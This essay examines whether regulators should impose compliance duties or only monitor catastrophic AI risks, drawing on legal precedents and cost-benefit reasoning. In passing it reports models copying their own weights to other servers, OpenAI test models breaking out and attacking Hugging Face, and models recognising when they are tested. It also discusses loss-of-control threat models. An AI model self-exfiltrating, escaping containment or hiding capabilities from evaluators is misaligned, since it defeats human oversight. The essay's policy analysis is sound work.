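# How Regulators Treat Catastrophic-Risk Hypotheses About AI: Compliance Duties or Monitoring

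## What regulators are choosing between

Some researchers think an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model could escape its developer's control and cause harm on a mass scale, while others think this will never happen. No such catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can settle the question by counting past cases. Regulators still have to decide whether to make AI companies guard against the danger now or to study and monitor it themselves until the evidence is stronger. They face the same choice about other feared harms, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help.

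*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, lists three conditions for an AI model to escape human control. The model would need the ability to get around that control, for instance by hiding its actions from its overseers or copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use that ability against its developers' intentions. Finally, someone would have to run it where it could do damage, such as with access to a power grid or large amounts of cloud computing.

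A regulator that only monitors would test new models for the dangerous abilities, look for signs of the tendency and track where companies use the models. It would publish the results, but companies could still release what they liked. A regulator that imposes duties would want the same tests, but it would require developers to run them before release and act on the results, perhaps by restricting what the model can access or by keeping a working way to shut it down.

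Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, when it had the opportunity, copied code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does) to new servers. The researchers had presented the weights to it as its own. Regulators would not know whether this result foreshadows a disaster. A regulator that monitors would record it and ask for more tests, since a staged experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. A regulator that can impose compliance duties would require the developer to put safeguards in place before any customer could use the model.

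The evidence also changes while regulators deliberate. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for severe loss of control. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with limited immediate consequences. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves the public exposed.

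### Risks, hazards and hypotheses

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and each law sets its own threshold. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the number of people at more than 100. Legislators chose these numbers, and no scientific finding supports one over the other.

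Existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Writers often treat catastrophic and existential risks as the same thing. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines "catastrophic and existential risks" in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) as a single category of widespread harms that are difficult to reverse. But a cyberattack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition and would have little effect on humanity's long-term future. An argument that depends on the risk of extinction does not necessarily apply to a smaller disaster.

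There are two main routes to such harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others, for example to design a weapon. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it, which can range from a contained incident to an irreversible takeover. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which is one reason people can disagree about whether loss of control has already happened. The two routes can also overlap, since someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

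The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A catastrophic-risk hypothesis is a claim that a technology could cause a catastrophe by a stated route, made before any such catastrophe has occurred. One such hypothesis is that a model could give a novice expert help with a pathogen, and the novice could then release it and kill thousands. Scientists can test parts of the route, such as whether the help improves a novice's laboratory work. Reliable results on one part may confirm a hazard without providing a probability for the whole route.

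Companies have already had to act under this kind of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers considered this sufficient reason to add the safeguards, though they had not shown that the models would provide such help.

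### Five steps of rising strictness

The mildest option for a government is to require nothing of companies and pay for public research and horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of risks that are not yet established. Horizon scanning differs from monitoring, which is the continuing collection of evidence on known risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets an agenda for such work, including secure infrastructure for testing models and ways to assess loss-of-control risk. Companies may still manage risks voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

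Reporting duties are the first binding step. They are compliance duties, meaning legal obligations on a company that the state can enforce by penalty or order. They require the company to disclose plans, test results or incidents, but they do not set a level of safety. Under a pure reporting duty, a developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

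A company can report only the risks it has looked for, so stricter laws require developers to examine their models for dangerous capabilities and document how they will handle them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on such rules, under which developers implement and publish safety frameworks. The state laws therefore combine reporting with assessment. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. If a law requires only assessment and documentation, the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

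Safety standards take that decision away from the developer by legally requiring a level of safety or a set of safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an initial set: thorough risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, standard protocols that tie the assessed risk to whether and how the developer may release the model, and new assessments when significant information turns up later. A standard can be much vaguer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that US Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, together with a government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable care against harm, and a court or an agency must work out what "reasonable" means for a technology with little track record. Even a precise standard accepts some residual risk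 after the required safeguards are in place.

The strictest options are prior approval, caps and bans. Prior approval requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas under a standard it could normally release the model and answer for it afterwards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe one such proposal in the US Senate, the MONITOR Act, which would apply to advanced models. A cap would limit a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used in training. A ban would forbid a whole class of systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

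Real bills mix these steps. All three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. A rule's strictness on paper is also a poor guide to its effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring assessments before release binds developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The strictest rule doesn't have to cost the most, either. The institute estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and licensing them could burden an economy less than requiring five thousand companies to fill in a reporting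 form.

Liability differs from these steps because it takes effect after the harm. Courts make a company pay those it has injured, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. Legislators need not specify safeguards in advance, which is useful when nobody is sure what will go wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give other obligations consequences, but calls it the hardest part to define because someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard. Bengio and colleagues note that when several AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) interact, it may be hard to identify how a failure occurred and who should answer for it. Liability is also less useful for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and an existential catastrophe would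 leave no one to sue.

### Where the options overlap

A reporting duty is both a compliance duty and a form of monitoring, because companies face a penalty for failing to report and their reports give regulators evidence. California's legislators justify incident reports in the findings of SB 53 on the ground that they let the government monitor emerging threats. Without such a duty, a regulator sees only what companies choose to show it, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. So someone who wants to wait for better evidence has a good reason to support at least one compliance duty. Much of the disagreement is about stronger duties, which require safeguards as well as information.

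Compliance duties also depend on monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues call for disclosure rules and whistleblower protections alongside safety standards, because a regulator that doesn't know what companies are doing internally will struggle to choose the right targets.

A law can also combine the options by requiring only monitoring at first and imposing a stricter duty once a trigger is met. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance, such as a test result or an incident. For example, a legislature might decide today to require prior approval once any model copies itself to an outside server without being instructed to. Choosing the condition is difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains hard to assess the thresholds at which models are so likely to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory, and that capabilities may interact in ways that hide when a model crosses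 one.

The World Internet Conference recommends both approaches, for different harms. It favours sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate slowly, and testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, when consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. But it concedes that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood, which is the usual reason for studying a problem before regulating it.

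### The two arguments

Few authors lay out either case in full, but its parts recur across the literature. The argument for early duties has four premises:

1. The harm would be irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Proof may come too late to prevent it.
4. Duties would reduce the risk at a tolerable cost.

Therefore regulators should impose duties now.

Irreversibility follows fairly directly from the harms people fear. Deaths cannot be reversed, and a severe loss of control is by definition one that nobody can easily undo, though a billion dollars of property damage, which also counts as catastrophic in California, is not irreversible in the same way. The claim about probability is deliberately modest, requiring only a judgement that the chance is too large to ignore rather than a numerical estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts hold this view of loss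 of control, while others find the scenarios implausible. Proof of danger may also come too late, since Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. Tests may not help enough, because Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until the model is in use. Anderljung and colleagues expect their standards to reduce the chance that developers release models with unknown dangerous capabilities, though they admit that a regime could overregulate and stifle innovation.

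The argument for monitoring first also has four premises:

1. Nobody knows the probability.
2. Knowledge is improving.
3. Premature rules do harm.
4. Watching will give enough warning to act in time.

Therefore regulators should study and watch now, and impose duties if the evidence comes to warrant them.

A regulator that doesn't know whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million has trouble judging how much spending on safety is justified. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as unusually ambiguous. They also report that the evidence on several AI risks grew substantially within a year, so legislators who write a rule later could base it on more evidence.

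Premature rules can do harm beyond compliance costs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a general-purpose model makes a poor regulatory target because people use the same model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. Rules for the model itself have to rely on features common to all these uses, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor indicators of danger. Such rules apply broadly but have little substance. Wang and colleagues would have regulators target uses and impacts instead. Their objection is to a particular kind of duty, and it is compatible with strict rules for specific uses, such as AI in pathogen laboratories.

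The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* supports the premise about warning. It holds that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually and that early detection would allow people to intervene. Some sceptics Bengio and colleagues cite go further and expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.

The arguments for early duties and for monitoring contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A person can believe that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe and also that it is too high to ignore. They can also support early duties while expecting better knowledge next year. The arguments conflict directly over the downsides of duties and over timing. If duties would do more harm than good, the case for them fails, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The case for monitoring fails if the warning would come too late, even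 if the science improves quickly.

The answer on timing may also depend on how a company releases its model. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it when signs of misuse appear. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so a warning after release is no help with that model. A regulator could reasonably only monitor models that stay on the developer's servers but require safeguards before a developer publishes weights.

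## How law separates a real risk from conjecture

Courts and agencies dealt with unproven risks of catastrophe long before advanced AI. They have had to rule on antibiotic resistance that nobody had traced to a farm, cancer at exposure levels nobody had studied, reactor accidents that had never happened, and a particle accelerator that a few people thought would destroy the Earth. In each case, they had to decide how much evidence the law requires before the state may, or must, act on a feared harm.

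None of the resulting tests governs AI directly, and legislatures often have more freedom than the tests suggest. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), the US Supreme Court held that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". An agency that writes rules under a statute needs a stronger basis than that, and the European Union's institutions must defend even general legislation against a claim that it is disproportionate. The tests therefore matter most once lawmakers have told an agency to regulate AI risks. Lawmakers can also use them as models for wording a threshold. The EU's AI Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and California's SB 53 to a "foreseeable and material" risk, but a developer cannot tell from either phrase how much evidence is enough.

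### Precaution without conclusive proof

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty need not prevent action against serious harm. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as a basis for political action when uncertainty prevents a full analysis of risks or of costs and benefits. The principle began in environmental policy, and EU law has extended it to public health and consumer safety.

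The leading EU case is about antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers used to add small doses to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, withdrew permission for four of these additives, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, and that related medicines would then stop working. Scientists had not proved that virginiamycin had harmed anyone in this way. The Council acted even though the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in the evidence.

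Pfizer sued the Council, supported by Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers. In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the EU's General Court, rejected all of Pfizer's complaints, including that the Council had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle, according to a summary by the UN's environment programme, UNEP (2002).

*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the passages that limit when the institutions can act. They do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they cannot act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. Before invoking the principle, they must carry out a risk assessment that estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be.

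The court allowed the Council to act on antibiotics because the dispute was about the size of the danger and the strength of the evidence for it. Biologists accepted that resistance could in principle pass from animals to people, but they disagreed about how often it did and whether it mattered for patients. The court let the Council depart from its own advisers if it gave scientific reasons of comparable weight. It did not let regulators demand "zero risk", because no manufacturer can prove that a product will never harm anyone.

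The judgment mainly settles what EU institutions may do. But Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the precautionary principle as a limit on their discretion too. An EU regulator can lose in court for being too lax, as the European Commission did in 2007 when the same court annulled its approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it.

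### Benzene and significant risk

The U.S. Supreme Court asked more of a regulator in 1980, in a decision usually known as the Benzene case. It struck down a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in 1978 from ten parts of benzene per million parts of air to one.

Nobody disputed that heavy exposure to benzene causes leukaemia. A Turkish doctor had found 13 cases per 100,000 among shoemakers, compared with an expected six, but those workers had breathed between 150 and 650 parts per million. Workers at two Ohio factories had at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, and the report that reached OSHA wrongly put their exposure at 15 parts per million or less. OSHA had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, so it relied on a general policy for substances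 that cause cancer. It presumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

Five justices voted against the new limit, but they did not all agree on why. The statute let OSHA issue standards that were reasonably necessary for "safe" workplaces, and Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that the change would reduce it.

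Stevens wrote that if the odds were one in a billion that someone would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly could not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapours containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. He also mentioned a possible saving of two lives every six years in a workforce of 30,000. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about one worker in 2,000, which is fairly close to the one-in-a-thousand example. But OSHA had never found that a risk of this size was significant, and Stevens would not make that finding for the agency.

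Stevens and two colleagues wanted OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a significant risk. The agency did not have to show that any worker would more likely than not die. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death would be enough if the evidence showed that the risk was more likely than not that high.

Stevens did not expect regulators to wait for deaths. OSHA could use cautious assumptions and risk protecting people too much, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. But it could not make industry prove safety instead of finding a risk itself. Justice Powell would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits, and four dissenters would have upheld OSHA's limit. The justices were interpreting one statute, so Congress could write an AI law with a lower threshold.

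### The rule on improbable catastrophes

The United States also had a rule written for unlikely catastrophes. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project. The Act requires them to study the project's effects but leaves the decision to them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, said that if an agency could not get important information and wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

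*Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, an appeal ruling about herbicides, recounts an earlier case in which a court made the Army Corps of Engineers analyse a catastrophic supertanker spill before an oil port was built. The judges noted that everyone in the earlier case accepted that a spill was improbable and the uncertainty was about its effects, whereas nobody knew how likely the herbicides were to cause any harm at all. The position with AI is closer to the herbicide case.

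Many agencies and companies disliked the requirement. In 1983 the council proposed guidance that would apply it only to harms above an initial threshold of probability. A critique in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) objected that this would "gut" worst-case analysis, which it described as the best practicable way to deal with improbable disasters, such as the failure of a dam near an earthquake fault. A probability threshold excludes the cases for which people wanted the analysis. The council withdrew the guidance and rewrote the rule.

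The new version, published in the Federal Register (1986), dropped the requirement for worst-case analysis, with the complaint that such analysis could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to evaluate "impacts which have catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low". The evaluation had to be supported by credible scientific evidence, could not rest on "pure conjecture", and had to stay within the "rule of reason", a doctrine from the courts that agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

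The council declined to define "credible" narrowly. It accepted "theoretical approaches or research methods generally accepted in the scientific community", so an agency did not need a past accident to study. Agencies had to report responsible opposing views as well as the view they preferred. They did not have to state a probability, although the council encouraged them to when they had reliable figures. They had to follow the procedure whenever relevant information was missing, and could not avoid it by pointing out that the science was thin.

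The only result was a better-informed document, since an agency that had accurately described a possible catastrophe could still approve the project. The rule therefore shows how much evidence justifies making officials consider a harm, which is much less than the evidence needed to restrict a company.

The rule is no longer in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the council had relied on to issue its regulations. The council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and in February it removed all of its environmental-review regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The Act itself still applies, and each agency now writes its own procedures.

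In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Scarlett (2025), chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, gave agencies guidance on implementing the act. The council's accompanying *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* keeps the duty to disclose that information is missing but has no clause on improbable catastrophes. The template treats a harm as reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough that "a person of ordinary prudence" would take it into account. It also excludes effects that a third party would have to initiate, and generally those at the end of a long causal chain. Agencies may depart from the template, but one that copies it will have much less reason to examine a remote disaster than it had in 1986.

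### Residual risk and accidents beyond the design basis

In nuclear law, everyone accepts that the danger is real, and the question is how much of it may remain. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a farm less than a mile from a planned reactor wanted the reactor's permit revoked. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. German law allowed a permit only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

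The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It accepted that the authorities could license a reactor despite a residual risk, since nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the harm, the lower it had to be. German lawyers usually describe the cut-off with another phrase from the judgment, "practical reason". Citizens have to accept the residual risk once experts who follow the state of science regard an accident as practically excluded.

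The judges also defended vague wording. They reasoned that a fixed technical standard would go out of date, whereas a reference to existing scientific knowledge forces the authorities to keep up, and that rigid rules could even reduce safety. A legislature that doesn't yet know which AI safeguards work could write its law the same way. Such a law leaves much of the decision about what is safe enough to officials and courts.

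The Constitutional Court also considered dangers that nobody can yet assess. The lower court had worried about the political and social consequences of relying on plutonium, but the Constitutional Court replied that these were matters for politicians, because judges had no legal criteria for deciding them. It added that where reasonable doubts are possible, the state has a constitutional duty to make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and that the legislature would have to act if those dangers became to some degree probable. This is close to a duty to monitor with a threshold for action, although the court left the political branches to judge when that threshold had been met.

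The court had said only that the state could accept the risk, and the reactor never ran. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, records that builders finished the reactor in 1985, that the state government, which wanted to leave nuclear power, refused it an operating licence, and that the project ended in 1991 for political reasons.

Engineers need something more definite than "as low as possible", so they work from a list of design-basis accidents, such as the rupture of a main cooling pipe or an earthquake of a given strength. The plant must withstand each one without losing the systems that protect the public. Accidents beyond the design basis are possible, but the regulator has judged them too unlikely to design the whole plant around. Regulators still addressed these accidents before 2011. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example,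 had required plants since 1988 to cope with a temporary loss of all alternating-current power. However, much of the preparation for a melting core was voluntary.

In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the operator had planned for about six. The water knocked out the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's list of design-basis accidents had underestimated how large a tsunami could be, and the plant had too little extra protection to withstand a larger one.

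Regulators responded by making more of the preparation compulsory. In 2012 the US commission ordered plants to keep portable pumps, generators and plans ready to cool the fuel after an extreme event, and it made this a permanent rule in 2019. Japan made measures against severe accidents mandatory in 2013. Operators had to be able to limit the damage from an event outside the plant's design, whatever its cause, but they still did not have to design a plant to survive every imaginable event unharmed. The American rule was contested to the end, and a majority of commissioners declined to include a requirement that plants protect the emergency equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

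Germany drew a different conclusion and set a date for leaving nuclear power. Kersten (2012) points out that it was odd for the government to treat the risk as unacceptable and then plan to run the last reactor until the end of 2022. If people really were in danger, the exit should have been immediate. The last plants closed in April 2023.

### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider is the closest precedent for a claim that a new technology could kill everyone. The European physics laboratory CERN uses this machine near Geneva to smash protons together at nearly the speed of light. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes fears that the collider would make microscopic black holes that could consume the planet, or particles called strangelets that could convert it into a lump of "strange" matter.

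Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in several countries and lost everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights declined to stop the launch in 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. An American suit failed the same year, and again on appeal in 2010. Daily Maverick (2010) quotes the appeal court as holding that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute sufficient injury", and reports that the US government was also the wrong defendant because it did not control the collider. The ruling concerned standing, meaning who may bring a case, so it does not settle what a regulator would have been allowed to do.

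The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010), which had also decided Kalkar, rejected the complaint as insufficiently substantiated. The complainant had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The judges did not accept that the size of the alleged harm could make up for the missing explanation. Even someone who fears the destruction of the Earth must show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster.

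Physicists answered the fear with safety reviews, and no regulator imposed special duties on CERN because of it. The reviews made the unusually good argument that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, without destroying them. A higher administrative court in Münster later relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports when it held that a danger was impossible according to the state of science (Live Science, *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*).

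Litigation may still have had an effect. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports that Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer and one of the plaintiffs in the American suit, said it had pressured CERN into a safety study it would not otherwise have done. But this is the account of a plaintiff who lost, and CERN had published a review before the suit. Cartlidge also describes an American lawyer who thinks courts must be willing to halt such experiments if necessary. Even if the physics was sound, it is uncomfortable that judges relied so heavily on the laboratory's own reports.

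### Three claims about AI

Nobody wrote these tests with AI in mind, and how a court would apply them is partly guesswork. But they give noticeably different results for different catastrophic-risk hypotheses.

The best-supported claim is that a model could help someone make a known weapon. Such weapons exist, and small groups have used them, as when a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. How much a model adds is still uncertain, but researchers can investigate this by comparing novices who have its help with novices who do not. An EU institution could therefore carry out the risk assessment that the Pfizer judgment requires, and a court would be unlikely to call the danger purely hypothetical.

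Under the Benzene test, the same claim needs more support. OSHA had good evidence of harm at high exposures and tried to regulate low ones. An AI agency would also be extrapolating if it concluded, from good evidence that a model answers laboratory questions well, that the model makes an attack much more likely. The agency could make cautious assumptions, but it would have to find that the added risk was significant. In 2025, developers were free to add safeguards merely because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. An agency under a statute like OSHA's could not require the same safeguards for that reason alone, because it would be making developers prove that their models were safe.

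The hypothesis that an AI model could escape and cause mass deaths combines two claims. There is now evidence that models can escape, since OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026, but not that an escape would lead to mass deaths. A regulator could reasonably defend a duty to contain models during testing by citing the intrusions that have already occurred, without relying on the risk of catastrophe. A far more burdensome duty that only the prevention of mass deaths could justify would be much more vulnerable to challenge in court.

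The nuclear approach fits this case fairly well. A regulator could treat ordinary escape attempts as part of the design basis and require developers to show that their containment withstands them. For an escape that defeats the containment, it could require the developer to be able to cut off the model's computing power, cancel its passwords and warn others. Those measures are useful even if people disagree about how likely an escape is or how it would begin. But reactor engineers can calculate how a pipe breaks, while nobody has a comparably complete list of the ways a model might escape.

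Extinction by superintelligence is the hardest claim to support under any of these tests, because no superintelligent system exists. Experiments can provide evidence on some of the steps, such as whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but the rest of the case for extinction depends mostly on argument. An agency bound by the Benzene test would probably fail it, because the agency could not show that the risk more likely than not exceeded any given level. The EU test requires less, but a court could well find that a duty based on this claim alone was founded on conjecture.

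The 1986 environmental rule would have been more favorable, because it allowed support from theory as well as experiments and required agencies to report responsible minority opinions. The dispute would have been over whether reasoning about a future superintelligence counts as a method that scientists generally accept. Under the current template, an agency could omit the subject as too remote. It could also omit weapons misuse, the best supported of the three claims, because a third party has to carry out the attack.

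The claim that AI could cause human extinction is harder to dismiss than the claim that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Scientists overwhelmingly rejected the collider claim, and cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. AI researchers disagree about loss of control, and there is no comparable natural record of harmless superintelligences. But the absence of a refutation is not evidence of a significant risk, and OSHA lost the Benzene case because it reasoned as if it were.

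### Where the tests part ways

The sources differ most in how they treat severity. Under Kalkar, the acceptable probability falls as the harm grows, so a regulator could demand much more protection against a million deaths than against ten. The Benzene illustrations give the odds for a single person and do not account for whether victims die separately or all at once. Under the 1986 rule, officials had to consider catastrophes even if their probability was low, but the rule attached no consequence to their findings. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI deserves action even at very low odds will find support in the German decision but little in the American one. But even the German court did not demand certainty, and the sliding scale gives no guidance when nobody can estimate the probability.

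They also differ on who bears the burden of proof. OSHA had to establish the risk before it could tighten the rule, whereas the German reactor operator had to take every necessary precaution before it could get a licence. An AI law that requires prior approval would therefore leave the developer to resolve the uncertainty, while one that lets companies release models until an agency objects would leave that to the agency. This choice could decide the outcome because the evidence on AI is so incomplete.

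These thresholds are too strict for deciding which research to fund. Courts want evidence before imposing a duty because it restricts a company that may be doing no harm. A study costs public money but forbids nothing, so it only needs a question that matters and a reasonable prospect of learning something. A claim that is too conjectural for a rule can still be well worth investigating, since that is how anyone finds out whether it is right. In 1974, for example, OSHA's research arm saw a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia, left the exposure limit alone and called for more studies. Two years later it considered the causal link proved, though it still did not know how the danger varied with the dose.

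Compulsory monitoring falls in between. Stevens suggested that if OSHA properly set a limit of five parts per million, it could still make employers monitor and medically test workers exposed to less, to find out whether the limit was too high. By analogy, an AI agency might justify compulsory testing and incident reports for models it does not yet have the evidence to restrict. The analogy is weaker for the more extreme AI hypotheses, because benzene was known to cause cancer at some dose and nobody has established the equivalent for them.

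## Whether an uncertain probability can justify a duty

A duty can satisfy every legal test and still cost more than it is worth. Economists check this by comparing its cost with the harm they expect it to prevent. A duty pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe in a given year without the duty, and *r* the fraction of that risk that the duty removes. *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, including a money value for each death, and *C* is the duty's yearly cost. The duty is worth having if *p* is higher than the break-even probability, *C* / (*r* × *L*).

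Suppose a duty costs $2 billion a year and guards against a loss of $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If it reduces the risk by 10%, the break-even probability is 0.2% a year, or one in 500. If it reduces the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability is 2%, or one in 50. The result changes in proportion to the loss:

| Loss | Break-even probability if the duty removes 10% of the risk | Break-even probability if it removes 1% |
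|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2% a year | 20% a year |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% a year | 2% a year |
| $100 trillion | 0.02% a year | 0.2% a year |

The size of *r* matters as much as the size of *p*, although people who argue about AI risk mostly argue about *p*. Someone who puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1% a year should support this duty if it removes a tenth of the risk and oppose it if it removes a hundredth. It is hard to see how anyone could measure *r* directly, since there have been no AI catastrophes.

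*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in losses. On those figures, a duty costing $2 billion would break even if it removed 2% of the added risk. But the calculation assumes that AI gives this much help, and the evidence for that is mixed.

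A regulator needs to know only whether *p* is above or below the break-even value, not its exact value. If every credible estimate lies between 0.5% and 5% a year, a duty that breaks even at 0.2% is worth its cost even though the experts disagree. The decision is harder when some estimates are above the break-even value and others are below it. A regulator who wants the best result on average would then average the estimates, and the high ones largely determine the result. If the regulator has equal confidence in a forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, and it would barely change if the second forecaster said one in a billion. The decision then depends on whether the high estimate deserves any confidence.

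### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is reliable enough to inform policy. An insurer can predict car accidents because it has records of many similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. No such reference class exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

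A tested theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often one large enough to do so would hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts they have observed. Nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the physics of asteroids. The method also doesn't address loss of control.

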